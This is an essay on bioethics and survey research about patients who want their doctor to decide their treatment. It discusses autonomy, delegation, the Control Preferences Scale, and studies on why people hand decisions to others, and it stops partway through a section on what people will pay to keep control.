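# People Who Prefer Others to Decide for Them, and Whether Self-Determination Can Be Waived

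## What it means to let someone else decide

Self-determination means making the decisions about one's own life, and also the right to do so. The bioethicists DeGrazia and Millum hold in *Autonomy* (2021) that the emphasis on patients making their own decisions has transformed both clinical practice and research. But many competent adults would rather have someone else make their important decisions, and the best evidence about them comes from patients who want their doctor to choose. Their preference raises a practical question about what the doctor should do and two questions of principle: whether a person can waive a right to decide, and whether deciding for oneself has any value for someone who doesn't want to.

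Suppose a man of sixty-two has early prostate cancer, confined to the gland. His urologist offers him surgery to remove the prostate, radiotherapy, or monitoring, which means regular tests and no treatment unless the cancer shows signs of advancing. He is clear-headed and understands what she tells him. When she finishes, he says, "You choose."

The man is invented, but a large British trial called ProtecT compared the same three options. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues randomly assigned 1,643 men whose cancers had been found through a blood test to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy, and reported the results in *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*. After a median of fifteen years, prostate cancer had killed 3.1% of the monitoring group, 2.2% of the surgery group and 2.9% of the radiotherapy group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.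 A review, *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, gives these figures but also reports that the cancer had spread to other parts of the body in 9.4% of the monitoring group, about twice the rate in either of the other groups.

*Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring* reports that, over six years, surgery harmed sexual function and continence more than monitoring did, and radiotherapy harmed sexual and bowel function more, while general physical and mental health were similar in all three groups. Cancerworld reported that some of the urinary and sexual effects may last up to twelve years. Freddie Hamdy, who led the trial, said the diagnosis is no reason to panic or rush a decision, so the man in the example can't claim he has to decide urgently.

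The medical evidence alone, then, doesn't determine which option is best for him. It also doesn't apply exactly to a man with confirmed low-risk disease, because more than a third of the men in ProtecT had intermediate or high-risk cancers and their monitoring lacked today's MRI scans. The urologist knows more about the numbers than he does, but unless he tells her, she doesn't know how much he would mind incontinence or how well he would sleep with an untreated tumour. Expert deference, which is following another person's judgment because it is more likely to be right, can therefore help him with only part of the decision.

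### Information, weighing and the final say

"You choose" is ambiguous because a patient can hand over at least three things: receiving the information, weighing the options, and making the final decision. He can give up any one of them and keep the others.

Some patients might want every figure but not want to choose. Another might ask the doctor to leave out the percentages but keep a veto, so that she recommends an option and he tells her whether he can accept it. The man with prostate cancer could do most of the weighing himself, by explaining that he dreads incontinence and doesn't much mind repeated tests, and leave only the final decision to her. She would probably then choose monitoring. Handing over the final say is delegation, which means authorising someone else to make a decision on one's behalf. He would be delegating even though her decision rested almost entirely on his preferences.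 Asking for advice and taking it is weaker than delegation, even if the patient always takes it, because he could have said no.

In practice these parts are hard to separate. DeGrazia and Millum describe an experiment in which patients in a clinic waiting room watched one of two videos about angioplasty, a procedure that widens a narrowed artery. One video ended with the statement that 99% of patients have none of the complications, and the other with the statement that one in a hundred has them. When the procedure's only purpose was to relieve chest pain, significantly more of those who saw the 99% version said they would agree to it. The choice was hypothetical, so the result is only modest evidence about real choices. Still, the urologist can tell her patient either that 97 men in 100 on monitoring did not die of their cancer within fifteen years, or that 3 did. If he keeps the final say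 but leaves her to sift the information, he has probably given her more influence over the decision than he thinks.

### Capacity and informed consent

The request would not be puzzling if the man were unable to decide. Doctors and bioethicists assess this ability as decision-making capacity. Schwan's *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters* divides it into four abilities: understanding the relevant information, appreciating that it applies to one's own situation, reasoning about the options, and communicating a choice. For example, a patient who can recite the side effects of surgery but is sure they happen only to other people understands the information but doesn't appreciate that it applies to him.

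Capacity is specific to each decision. Someone may have the capacity to choose between two tablets but not to decide whether to have an operation, and on the usual view the required level of ability rises with the stakes. Sessums and colleagues, whom Schwan cites, estimated that 2.8% of healthy elderly adults and 26% of medical inpatients lacked capacity. So when a hospital patient says "you choose," the doctor has some reason to check whether the patient prefers to leave the decision to her or can't follow it.

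The man in the example passes any such check. He is able to choose a treatment himself, but he has decided to let his doctor choose. Since capacity is relative to the decision, we should ask what he must understand to make that decision. Presumably he must understand that the treatments differ in ways he will have to live with, and that someone else will decide which one he gets. It is less clear that he needs to know the rate of metastasis.

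Informed consent is the rule that a patient should receive treatment only if he knows enough about its nature and effects to make a decision, and agrees to it on that basis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* calls it perhaps the most important constraint on the relation between physician and patient, and many writers derive it from respect for autonomy. "You choose" fits the rule badly, because the man agrees in advance to whatever she picks, based on his trust in her and hardly at all on the facts about the treatment.

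That need not make his agreement defective. DeGrazia and Millum hold that a person acts autonomously when he acts intentionally, with sufficient understanding and sufficient freedom from controlling influences, and when he decided, *or could have decided*, in light of his own values. A man who could have consulted his values but didn't bother can still meet that last condition. If he also refused to listen, he may not have sufficient understanding.

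### What the word "autonomy" covers

People who disagree about such a patient may be using "autonomy" in different senses. Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, lists four meanings of the word as applied to a person: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of governing oneself, an ideal of character based on that condition, and the sovereign authority to govern oneself, which is a right.

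Whether the man is "giving up his autonomy" depends on whether autonomy means a capacity, a condition or an ideal. He still has the capacity, since he could choose tomorrow if he had to. His condition has changed a little, because on this matter he isn't governing himself, or is doing so only indirectly. The ideal is more demanding, since it requires the character of someone who is "his own person", with independent judgment and a habit of critical reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* says that few people, if any, may ever reach this ideal, so perhaps he falls short of it as almost everyone else does.

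The capacity for self-determination comes in degrees, but every adult above the threshold of competence has an equal right to it, including the right to decide foolishly. Feinberg models this right on the sovereignty of states. A state that grants home rule to one of its regions keeps its ultimate authority and can take the power back, whereas Britain gave up its sovereignty over India when it recognised Indian independence. A patient's "you choose" looks much more like home rule. Whether he could also give up the right itself, as Britain did, is a question about the difference between waiving a right and relinquishing it.

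DeGrazia and Millum draw a related distinction between autonomy as a ground of rights and autonomy as one component of a good life. As a component, it competes with others. A person can be more autonomous than a friend but also more depressed, and someone too intent on independence may miss out on relationships that involve relying on others. If that is right, autonomy's value as part of a good life does not rule out that a man might be better off handing over one decision.

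### Control and accord

A further ambiguity matters more for what follows, because it affects what a doctor owes a patient who asks her to choose. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, argues that appeals to autonomy mix two concerns. Autonomy as accord is having one's life go in line with one's own deep commitments, whoever makes the choice. Autonomy as control is having the final say over what is properly one's own to decide. (Enoch calls them nonalienation and sovereignty; Schwan prefers authenticity and sovereignty.)

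Schwan illustrates accord with two patients, adapted from Enoch, who arrive unconscious at an emergency room and need a blood transfusion to live. Pat would gladly accept one, but Chris is a Christian Scientist whose convictions forbid it. There is more reason to transfuse Pat than Chris, and since neither has decided anything, the difference must lie in their commitments. An example of control comes from Enoch, who imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt at dinner out of concern for his health. She keeps refusing even though he understands the risk and insists. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but she has still overstepped, because whether to salt his own dinner is up to him.

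Both concerns usually favor the same course, and Schwan thinks this is why capacity matters, since people who have it tend to choose in line with their commitments, and giving them control therefore tends to secure accord as well. The link looks weaker for someone who has the abilities but doesn't want to use them. If the man with prostate cancer is pressed to pick, he may name whichever treatment ends the conversation soonest. He would then have control, but he would quite possibly come to hate the treatment he chose.

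If the doctor books him for monitoring without asking, and it happens to be just what suits him, she has secured accord but violated his control. DeGrazia and Millum would call that paternalism, since she interferes with his decision for his own sake and without his consent. But in the example he did ask her to decide. She asks him a few questions about what he fears and how he lives, then chooses monitoring. It suits him, and his life goes in accord with his commitments. One can say that he also had control, because he had the final say and used it to appoint her, so that ignoring his request would be like withholding the salt. One can also say that he controlled only who would decide, and that someone else's judgment settled the treatment of his own body.

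Enoch argues that what a person *would* have chosen can sometimes satisfy the concern for accord, as it does with Pat, but not the concern for control. If Enoch asks for the salt, the fact that he would have declined it under other conditions doesn't justify refusing him. The man with prostate cancer, however, has made no actual choice of treatment for the doctor to override. Her well-founded guess that he would have picked monitoring contradicts nothing he has said, but it doesn't make the decision his.

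Enoch leaves open whether control matters in itself or only because it usually goes along with accord between a person's life and values. If control is only a means, a patient whose doctor chooses well for him has lost nothing. If it matters in itself, he may have lost something even when the monitoring his doctor chose suits him perfectly.

### When it is right to follow someone else

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify a person in subjecting his will to another's. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out his answer, which is that authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it. A person should follow an authority if he will act better on the reasons that already apply to him by following its directives than by relying on his own assessment, provided that the directives are themselves an attempt to weigh those reasons.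 He then stops acting on his own weighing of the case, though he still uses his judgment to recognise whom to follow. Raz makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. He thinks people partly create what is valuable in their own lives by choosing their projects, commitments and relationships, and another person's better judgment can't do that for them. Raz was writing about commands that impose duties, which a urologist doesn't issue, but the reasoning extends fairly naturally to a patient who lets her choose. Consent has only a marginal role in the theory, so the man's saying "you choose" would do little by itself to give her authority. Her authority would depend mainly on whether following her helps him act better on the reasons that apply to him, and on whether his treatment falls under the exception.

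The exception arguably covers this man's choice. Where the evidence doesn't favor any option, the right answer depends partly on how he ranks continence, sex and peace of mind, and he may not have a ranking until he makes one. Such a choice seems to be among those that shape a life, but he has no wish to shape his life in this respect. For Raz, reasons are facts that generally hold whether or not a person believes in them, so the man's indifference doesn't automatically cancel the exception. Yet the exception exists so that people can make their own lives, and it is odd to hold him to it when he would gladly be excused. This leaves open whether it applies to someone who does not care to decide.

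## How many people want others to decide, and how this is measured

Surveys differ widely on how many patients want their doctor to decide for them. *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded* (Ihrig, Maatouk and colleagues, 2020) found that only 0.7% of 7,169 German men with prostate cancer wanted to leave all treatment decisions to their doctor. *Patient engagement in decision making and associated factors* reports that 83.1% of 406 outpatients with chronic diseases in Ethiopia agreed that their care provider, rather than they themselves, should make the important medical decisions. Some of this gap presumably reflects real differences between the patients, but much of it comes from how researchers ask the question and count the answers.

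### The Control Preferences Scale

The most widely used instrument, and the one behind the German figure, is the Control Preferences Scale. The Canadian nursing researcher Lesley Degner and her colleagues developed it out of research on how people with life-threatening illnesses arrive at treatment decisions. Degner, Sloan and Venkatesh (1997), in *The Control Preferences Scale*, define what it measures as "the degree of control an individual wants to assume" when a medical decision comes up. The scale consists of five cards, each with a cartoon and a statement describing one role:

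- A: I decide.
- B: I decide, after seriously considering my doctor's opinion.
- C: My doctor and I share responsibility for deciding.
- D: My doctor decides, after seriously considering my opinion.
- E: My doctor decides.

In the original procedure, the patient compares the cards in pairs, saying each time which role she would rather have, until she has ranked all five from most to least preferred.

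*Preferences for treatment control among adults with cancer* (Degner and Russell, 1988) used full rankings to test the theory behind the scale, which is that each person has an ideal point on a line from keeping control, through sharing it, to giving it away. In the study, 60 cancer outpatients sorted cards describing different patterns of control. If a patient has an ideal point, she should like a card less the further it lies from that point. Someone whose favorite is D may put C or E second, but she shouldn't put A second, since B and C lie between A and D. Only 16 of the 120 possible rankings of five cards obey this rule. A patient who produces any other ranking has either misunderstood the task or doesn't think of control as a single line. Inferring ideal points from rankings is called unfolding, and the psychologist Clyde Coombs supplied the theory for it.

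Most researchers skip the ranking. In *An In-Depth Review of the History and Use of the Control Preference Scale*, Linder, Hite and colleagues (2011) looked at 35 studies that had used the scale at more than one time point. In 86% of them, patients answered a single question by choosing one of five statements. Linder and colleagues found this worrying because little is known about how well the single question works as a measure. At the least, it lacks the consistency check that the ranking provides.

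Researchers then usually classify answers A and B as "active", C as "collaborative" or "shared", and D and E as "passive".

### The same answers, counted twice

The grouping has a large effect on the headline figure. Singh and colleagues (2010), in *Preferred Roles in Treatment Decision Making Among Patients With Cancer*, pooled the individual records of 3,491 patients from six American and Canadian studies, 3,276 of whom had stated the role they preferred. Their results and the German ones look like this before any grouping:

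| Preferred role | Singh and colleagues | Ihrig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A: patient decides | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| B: patient decides after considering doctor's opinion | 21.5% | 30.0% |
| C: patient and doctor share responsibility | 49.1% | 62.2% |
| D: doctor decides after considering patient's opinion | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| E: doctor decides | 9.4% | 0.7% |

With the usual grouping, Singh and colleagues report that 26% of patients preferred an active role, 49% a collaborative one and 25% a passive one. These percentages change if the same answers are grouped differently. If we count D as shared, on the ground that a doctor who seriously considers the patient's opinion is sharing the decision with her, the passive group falls to 9.4% and the shared group rises to 64.4%. If we also count B as shared, as consistency seems to require, 85.9% of the patients want to share the decision and fewer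 than 5% want to decide alone.

The wider reading of "shared" has some merit. Sharing a decision means discussing the options and finding out what the patient cares about, and it doesn't require both parties to have an equal say at the end. *Patients' Preferences for Participation in Treatment Decision-Making at the End of Life*, an interview study of people with advanced cancer, counted B, C and D as shared.

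Patients who choose D want to delegate the decision just as much as those who choose E, so 25% is roughly the right figure for people who would delegate. The 9.4% is closer to the share who would also let the doctor weigh the options. Calling the whole 25% "passive" is misleading, because patients who choose D still expect the doctor to listen to them.

The German figures shrink even more, from 5.5% to 0.7%. They probably understate how many men with prostate cancer want to delegate, since a man who wants his doctor to choose has little reason to look for a decision aid. Of the 7,169 men, 4,624 were using an online decision aid when they answered, and another 1,625 belonged to online or face-to-face support groups.

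### Separating the wish to know from the wish to choose

A single scale from A to E also combines the information, the weighing of options and the final decision, though a patient can hand over each separately. Some instruments measure them separately. *Which questionnaires can be used to elicit patients' preferences regarding patient-provider consultations?* reviews the available questionnaires, including the Autonomy Preference Index, which dates from 1989 and scores the wish for information separately from the wish to make decisions. A patient can therefore score high on wanting to know and low on wanting to choose, a combination the five cards can't record.

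The health policy researcher Raisa Deber distinguished problem-solving from decision-making. Problem-solving covers tasks with right and wrong answers, such as establishing the diagnosis or estimating the risks of an operation. Decision-making is the choice among the remaining options, and it depends on what the patient wants from life. The distinction helps in interpreting surveys, because a patient who says "leave it to the doctor" may be thinking of the problem-solving, where deferring to an expert makes obvious sense, rather than the choice itself, which is a bigger step to hand over. Deber's group later compared preferred roles across twelve patient populations in Ontario in *Do people want to be autonomous patients?* (2007).

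The best evidence that people can want to be consulted without wanting to make the final decision comes from the 2002 General Social Survey, which asked a representative sample of 2,765 English-speaking American adults three questions about medical decisions. Fifty-two percent preferred to leave the final decision to their physician, and 44% preferred to rely on the physician for medical knowledge instead of looking for it themselves. But 96% wanted their doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinion. Since the same people answered all three questions, at least 48% of the sample must have wanted both to hear the choices and to let the doctor make the final decision, which is more than nine in ten of those who preferred to leave the decision to the doctor. The respondents were members of the public and not necessarily ill.

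The Ethiopian survey used statements similar to those in the Autonomy Preference Index, but its respondents appear much more deferential. In that survey, 83.1% thought the provider should make the important decisions, 87.2% would go along with the provider's advice even if they disagreed with it, and 69.5% would want the doctor to take greater control as their illness got worse. However, agreement with any of these statements counts as deference, so respondents who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out would appear to want others to decide for them.

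### Figures from 1984 to 2026

In 1984 Strull and colleagues surveyed 50 clinicians and 210 of their patients. Eighty percent of the patients preferred the clinician to make decisions about therapy, 19% preferred to share them, and only a few wanted to decide for themselves. The legal scholar Carl Schneider later relied on figures like these to argue against making patients decide. The 80% doesn't separate patients who wanted the clinician to consider their opinion from those who didn't mind either way, so it isn't comparable with the 9.4% who chose card E in the pooled cancer data.

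Patients may have become less willing to delegate over time. In *Patient preferences for shared decisions*, Chewning and colleagues reviewed 115 studies from 1980 to 2007. Most patients preferred to share decisions in 50% of the studies published before 2000 and in 71% of those published from 2000 on. This is decent evidence of a trend, but the review weighted every study equally, regardless of size. The questions also varied between studies. If later researchers more often offered sharing as a middle option, more patients would have chosen it even if attitudes had not changed.

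One way around the problem is to compare surveys that used the same question. Arora and McHorney (2000), in *Patient Preferences for Medical Decision Making*, analysed the answers of 2,197 American patients with chronic conditions. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* reports that 69% of them agreed with the statement that they would rather have their doctor make their medical decisions. Ruhnke, Tak and Meltzer (2020), in *Association of Preferences for Participation in Decision-making With Care Satisfaction Among Hospitalized Patients*, used the same statement with 13,902 patients admitted to a Chicago hospital between 2004 and 2012, and 71.1% agreed. The Chicago patients were in hospital and about half rated their own health as fair or poor, which may have raised their figure and hidden a real decline. Still, these two surveys show no sign of the trend that Chewning and colleagues found.

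Recent studies are mostly small and come from many countries. For *The role of medication timing and patient involvement in adherence to treatment for hypertension*, Akbaba, Dirik and Mert (2025) gave the Control Preferences Scale to 304 people with high blood pressure in the cardiology unit of a university hospital in Izmir, Turkey. Nearly two-thirds were 65 or older. Of the 304, 60.2% preferred a passive role, 27.0% a shared one and 12.8% an active one. The passive figure combines options D (the doctor decides after considering the patient's opinion) and E (the doctor decides alone), so we can't tell how many patients wanted to be consulted first. In *Decision-Making Preferences among Advanced Cancer Patients in a Palliative Setting in Jordan* (2023), 40.5% of 200 patients preferred a passive role.

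*Exploring Patient Preferences Related to Shared Decision-Making in Chronic Disease Management*, a 2024 survey of 409 Saudi outpatients with chronic diseases, found that 74.2% wanted to be involved in treatment decisions. This does not necessarily conflict with the Izmir results, because patients can want to be involved and still want the doctor to decide. Many of the Izmir patients might well have said they wanted to be involved too.

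*A Survey Study of Patient-Physician Communication and Treatment Decision-Making Preference* (Hanamoto, Iino and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 220 Japanese patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Thinking back to the start of treatment, 44.5% said they had wanted to decide together with their physician, and 27.7% had wanted the physician to make the final decision after considering their thoughts. The patients came from an advocacy group, and most of the 1,431 members who received the questionnaire didn't answer, so the sample probably leans toward people who take an interest in their treatment.

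These studies don't yield a single percentage. In a review of 31 studies, cited in *When attitudes and beliefs get in the way of shared decision-making*, a median of 27% of patients had a low desire for autonomy, close to the pooled cancer figure. A reasonable guess is that about a quarter of patients would give the doctor the final say when they could also choose to share the decision. Without that option, the figure can easily reach 70%.

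### Can we trust the answers?

The gap between 25% and 70% is a reason for doubt. The Chicago patients had four options, from "definitely agree" to "definitely disagree", and none was "we decide together", so anyone who would have chosen card C had to agree or disagree. Of the Chicago patients, 49.3% chose one of the two "somewhat" answers, almost the same share as chose the collaborative role in the pooled cancer data. That may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if both questions were detecting the same large middle group.

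The role people prefer also varies with education and age. Singh and colleagues found that 49% of cancer patients with only a grade school education preferred a passive role, compared with 32% of those who had finished high school and 22% of those with more education. So did 32% of patients over fifty and 21% of younger patients. Only 14% of Americans preferred a passive role, compared with 33% of Canadians. I would be wary of attributing this gap to national character, because 797 of the 900 Americans were cancer survivors looking back, while the Canadians answered around the time of diagnosis or before treatment.

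Illness also makes a difference. In a study of 108 hospital outpatients and 89 people who had come with them, the patients were more likely to want a passive role. Answers also depend on when and how researchers ask. Brom, Hopmans and colleagues (2014) reviewed 44 studies in *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*. On average, 29% of patients preferred a passive role when asked before the decision, and 36% when asked afterwards. Patients who know that the doctor decided may be adjusting their preference to fit. Brom and colleagues also found more passive answers to general questions than to questions about a specific treatment, so a person who says she leaves things to her doctor may still want a say in whether she has a mastectomy.

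Many patients find the question hard to answer. In the end-of-life interviews, almost all of them struggled to pick a card and could imagine wanting different roles for different decisions. In *Assessing patients' participation and quality of decision-making*, Entwistle, Watt and colleagues talked with 74 people about their answers to structured questions on who had decided, and found that they had a range of decisions in mind. One patient may be thinking of the choice of operation and another of when to come back for a blood test.

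The answers are still informative. Singh and colleagues cite a survey of 5,199 Wisconsin adults in which preferences changed little over time. Among the Japanese myeloma patients, 15.0% said they had at least some knowledge of the treatment options when treatment began, and 62.7% said they did once the disease was stable. Yet the share who wanted the physician to make the final decision after considering the patient's thoughts hardly changed, from 27.7% to 28.6%. The patients were recalling their earlier views, so this is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that people delegate only because they don't know enough.

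### Getting the role one wanted

Researchers can also use the Control Preferences Scale to compare the role patients wanted with the role they think they had. Among 2,742 cancer patients who reported both, Singh and colleagues found that about 61% got the role they preferred. Patients who wanted a passive role got it most often, in 73% of cases, compared with 52% of those who wanted to collaborate. Brom and colleagues found a similar average of 60%, though individual studies ranged from 31% to 97%. When the roles didn't match, patients had usually wanted more involvement than they got. The Japanese survey fits this pattern, since 44.5% had wanted to share the decision at the start of treatment and only 21.8% felt they had.

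A large American study by Kehl, Landrum and colleagues, *Shared decision making in cancer care* (2015), casts some doubt on the idea that doctors should find out which role each patient wants and provide it. The study analysed the answers of 5,315 patients with lung or colorectal cancer about 10,817 treatment decisions. According to The Hospitalist, 58% of the patients preferred to share decisions, 36% to control them and 6% to have the physician control them. Physicians in fact controlled 17% of the decisions.

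Medical News Today reports that just under 70% of patients who had shared the decision rated their care as excellent, compared with less than 60% of those whose physicians had made it for them. Of the same two groups, 58% and 44% rated their physician's communication as excellent. Between 67% and 68% of patients rated their care as excellent whichever role they had *wanted*. Even patients who preferred physician control gave lower ratings when they got it. Kehl and colleagues concluded that doctors should promote shared decisions with all cancer patients, including those who prefer a smaller role.

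The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Six percent of 5,315 is about 320 people, and only some of them had physicians who controlled the decision, so the finding about patients who wanted their physicians to decide and got their wish rests on a small group. The study also relied on patients' own reports of who had decided. Patients unhappy with their care may remember their doctors as more domineering than they were, which would produce the same correlation even if physician control did no harm. In a commentary that The ASCO Post quotes, Sarah Hawley and Reshma Jagsi pointed out that earlier research had linked satisfaction to the match between patients' preferred and actual roles, and they called for more research on the conflicting findings.

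In the Chicago data, 14.2% of patients who definitely disagreed with leaving decisions to their doctor were dissatisfied with their care overall, compared with 7.3% of those who definitely agreed. Ruhnke and colleagues recorded the preference soon after admission and the rating a month after discharge, so the care during that stay is unlikely to have shaped the preference. They suspect that people who want to take part in decisions expect more from their doctors and are more easily disappointed. But they didn't record who made the decisions, so it's unclear whether the satisfied patients had decisions made the way they wanted.

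Akbaba and colleagues claim that involvement in decisions helps people take their blood pressure tablets, but their study in Izmir recorded how much say patients wanted, not how much they were given. Of the patients who preferred an active or shared role, 81.0% reported taking their medicine as prescribed, compared with 50.8% of those who preferred a passive one. Pressing a reluctant patient to decide might not make him more likely to take his tablets.

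Another, simpler explanation for the low ratings in the study by Kehl and colleagues may be that most of the physician-controlled decisions involved little conversation. "The physician controlled the decision" describes both a urologist who asks what her patient fears and then chooses monitoring for him, and one who books him for surgery without asking anything. A patient who wanted his doctor to decide could reasonably be pleased with the first and resent the second. If lack of conversation explains the low ratings, they are a reason for doctors to ask such patients about their lives and worries before deciding, and a much weaker reason to make them choose.

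## Why people hand decisions over

A patient who tells his doctor to choose may believe that she knows more than he does. He may also be too ill to think about the choice, or want someone else to be responsible if the treatment goes badly. Patients with any of these motives could pick the same card on the Control Preferences Scale. Evidence about these motives comes partly from patients' own accounts and partly from experiments, mostly on healthy people, in which researchers change one feature of a choice and count how many participants pass it to someone else.

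### Expertise and trust

Deference to experts is the most obvious motive, and patients readily admit to it. Herran, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Treatment Selection in Acute Severe Ulcerative Colitis*, interviewed eleven hospital patients with a severe flare of ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the colon. A researcher explained three drug treatments to each patient before asking about their preferences. Nearly all the patients gave great weight to the specialist's opinion. One, who said "I didn't go to med school!", found it disconcerting when doctors laid out every option and asked for a choice.

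But all eleven of these patients preferred to decide with their doctor. Seven chose the drug upadacitinib, mainly because it comes as a pill, which one athlete who traveled often found more appealing than regular infusions. The patients deferred to the doctor on which drugs work, a question Deber would call problem-solving, but they had firm views about how treatment should fit into their lives.

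Trust is related to expert deference but goes further, since a patient can think his doctor knowledgeable and still doubt that she will apply her knowledge to his own case. One of the colitis patients wanted the physician to take the "majority role" in the decision, provided the physician had examined the patient and reviewed the patient's history thoroughly. Another complained about doctors who relied on their experience with other patients and had no idea what he was going through. Eleven people at one American hospital are too few to show how common such trust is, but their comments suggest that it depends on what the doctor has taken the trouble to learn about the patient.

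### Exhaustion and fear

Carl Schneider collected many more accounts for "The Reluctant Patient", a chapter of his book *The Practice of Autonomy*. In *The Life of the Sick Person* (1998), an excerpt from that chapter, he attacks an argument that he thinks underlies much of bioethics. The argument is that people want to make all the decisions that shape their lives, that few decisions shape a life more than medical ones, and that patients therefore want to make their own medical decisions. Schneider thinks the first premise is exaggerated even for healthy people, and he adds that sick people are often frightened, dull-witted and weary.

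His evidence comes largely from memoirs. One cancer patient was too tired to read a newspaper for more than fifteen minutes. After a stroke, the choreographer Agnes de Mille found that every simple act now took skill. She resisted her doctors' attempts to explain the medical details because she wanted to save her energy for surviving. Some patients enjoyed having someone look after them, and others were bored by medicine. The writer Wilfrid Sheed wanted his doctors to tell him what to do and then talk about the World Series.

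Schneider's most telling examples are doctors who fell ill themselves. One doctor with cancer knew as much as anyone about X-rays and could easily have examined the new ones on the way back to the clinic, but never did, out of horror at what they might show. Because this patient was an expert, fear can explain the avoidance but deference to experts can't.

People who publish memoirs about their illnesses are not a random sample, and Schneider chose the passages, so they show that these motives exist but not how common they are. Some of the motives may be temporary. *Patients' preference for involvement in medical decision making* (2006), a review of earlier research, concluded that patients' preferences may change at different stages of an illness. However, the Japanese myeloma patients' preferences hardly changed once their disease was stable, and we would expect them to have delegated less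 by then if exhaustion were the main reason for delegating.

### Regret and blame

Schneider also quotes a study in which people asked to donate a kidney to a relative tended to describe what they had done as "no decision at all". The researchers thought these people wanted to be rid of responsibility for a choice that might end in disaster.

Steffel and Williams (2017), in *Delegating Decisions*, tested a similar idea in eight experiments. They distinguish disappointment, which people feel when something turns out badly, whoever caused it, from regret, which they feel when they were responsible. Delegation can spare someone regret even if it doesn't improve the result. In a pilot study, 196 people imagined getting an ice cream they didn't like. They rated their responsibility at 5.9 out of 7 if they had picked the flavour, but 4.5 if they had asked the server to pick.

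In the main experiments, Steffel and Williams varied how hard the choice was. They offered 366 students free earphones and let them choose a pair or leave the choice to the experimenter. 11% delegated when the options were earbuds and over-the-head headphones, compared with 28% when the options were two very similar pairs of earbuds. In a medical version, 296 students imagined they had a neck injury and had to decide whether to have surgery. Of those who read about the options in plain language, 20% asked the doctor to choose, compared with 38% of those who read the same information in medical jargon. The students were not real patients, but the result is still a reason for doctors to try explaining the options more simply before agreeing to choose for a patient.

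Someone who doesn't care which of two similar pairs of earphones he gets may also delegate just to save trouble. Steffel and Williams tried to rule out such indifference by asking 815 people to imagine choosing a new physician, either bound for a year or free to switch at any time. Participants delegated more often when the choice was difficult (44% against 29%), while its importance made no detectable difference. However, they rated the binding choice only slightly more important, at 4.9 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a choice between surgery and radiotherapy. Indifference remains a plausible motive when little is at stake or when a patient finds two treatments equally acceptable.

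A further experiment asked 823 people about two ice cream flavours and measured how much regret and disappointment they expected to feel. They were more inclined to delegate when the flavours were close in appeal, but expected regret explained only a small part of that effect. Most of it was explained by how difficult people found the choice, separately from their answers about regret. Steffel and Williams conclude that delegation is rooted in the wish to avoid regret, which seems to me stronger than their data support.

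People were also more willing to hand a choice to someone who knew more. When 403 people imagined renting one of two foreign films, 68% let a friend pick if the friend had seen both, and 42% did if the friend had seen neither. Deference to expertise does not easily explain the 42%, since that friend knew no more about the films than they did.

People seem especially eager to avoid blame when someone else will bear the consequences. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'* describes experiments in which people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice for someone else as one for themselves. The World Economic Forum's *With great power, comes great responsibility* (2016) adds that people facing unappealing options would delegate to anyone who could take the blame, even someone with no relevant knowledge. They were less willing to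 delegate if they would remain officially responsible.

### Parents who decide about life support

Few choices carry more potential for blame than whether to let one's child die. In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) compared nine American and ten French interviews with parents whose newborn babies had died after a decision to limit life support. Doctors in the United States asked parents to decide, while doctors in France made the decision themselves and presumed the parents' consent.

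The American parents often expressed guilt. One mother said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." None of the French parents mentioned guilt, and most described less distress. But parents in both countries were ambivalent. Some Americans were glad to have taken part but wished they hadn't had to choose, while some French parents thought doctors shouldn't decide alone. Almost all the parents wanted information.

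Botti and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has weaknesses. The American parents had less continuity of care, and the French parents may have trusted doctors more to begin with. Orfali and Gordon's *Autonomy Gone Awry*, the wider study from which the interviews came, also found French parents more satisfied and better able to cope, but it couldn't separate the effect of deciding from the effects of the two hospital systems.

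Botti and colleagues ran experiments in which 177 American students imagined being the parents of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of three versions. In one, the parents chose between withdrawing treatment, in which case Julie would die, and continuing it, with a 40% chance of death or crippling brain damage. In another, the doctors explained both options and said they had decided to withdraw treatment. In the third, the doctors announced the withdrawal without mentioning an alternative.

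On a nine-point scale of negative feeling, students who chose to withdraw treatment averaged 7.35. Those whose doctors explained both options and then decided averaged 6.61, but those whose doctors mentioned no alternative averaged 7.53, no better than the choosers. So students felt better when doctors decided for them only if the doctors had explained both options. In a second experiment, the doctors decided to continue treatment. Again, students who hadn't chosen felt better than choosers, whether or not they agreed with the doctors.

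Botti and colleagues suggest that choosers feel worse because they see themselves as the cause of the tragedy. To test this, they had the doctors in a third experiment say that, in their opinion, withdrawing treatment was the only option left. The gap between choosers and nonchoosers disappeared, as predicted, but partly because the nonchoosers felt worse than before (6.89 instead of 6.40), which the explanation doesn't account for.

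The students disliked having to choose, but were reluctant to give the choice up. In the first experiment, choosers rated how much they liked their position at 1.6 out of 9, while nonchoosers who knew both options rated it at 6.5. When asked how much they would prefer the opposite position, choosers averaged only 2.7 and the same nonchoosers 4.8. Perhaps the choosers thought a parent has a duty to decide, however painful it is.

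### The price of control

Economists have tried to measure how much people value control by finding out what they will pay to keep it. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reported that most subjects valued the right to decide at more than it earned them. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) used a simple version of this method, in which participants could bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly.

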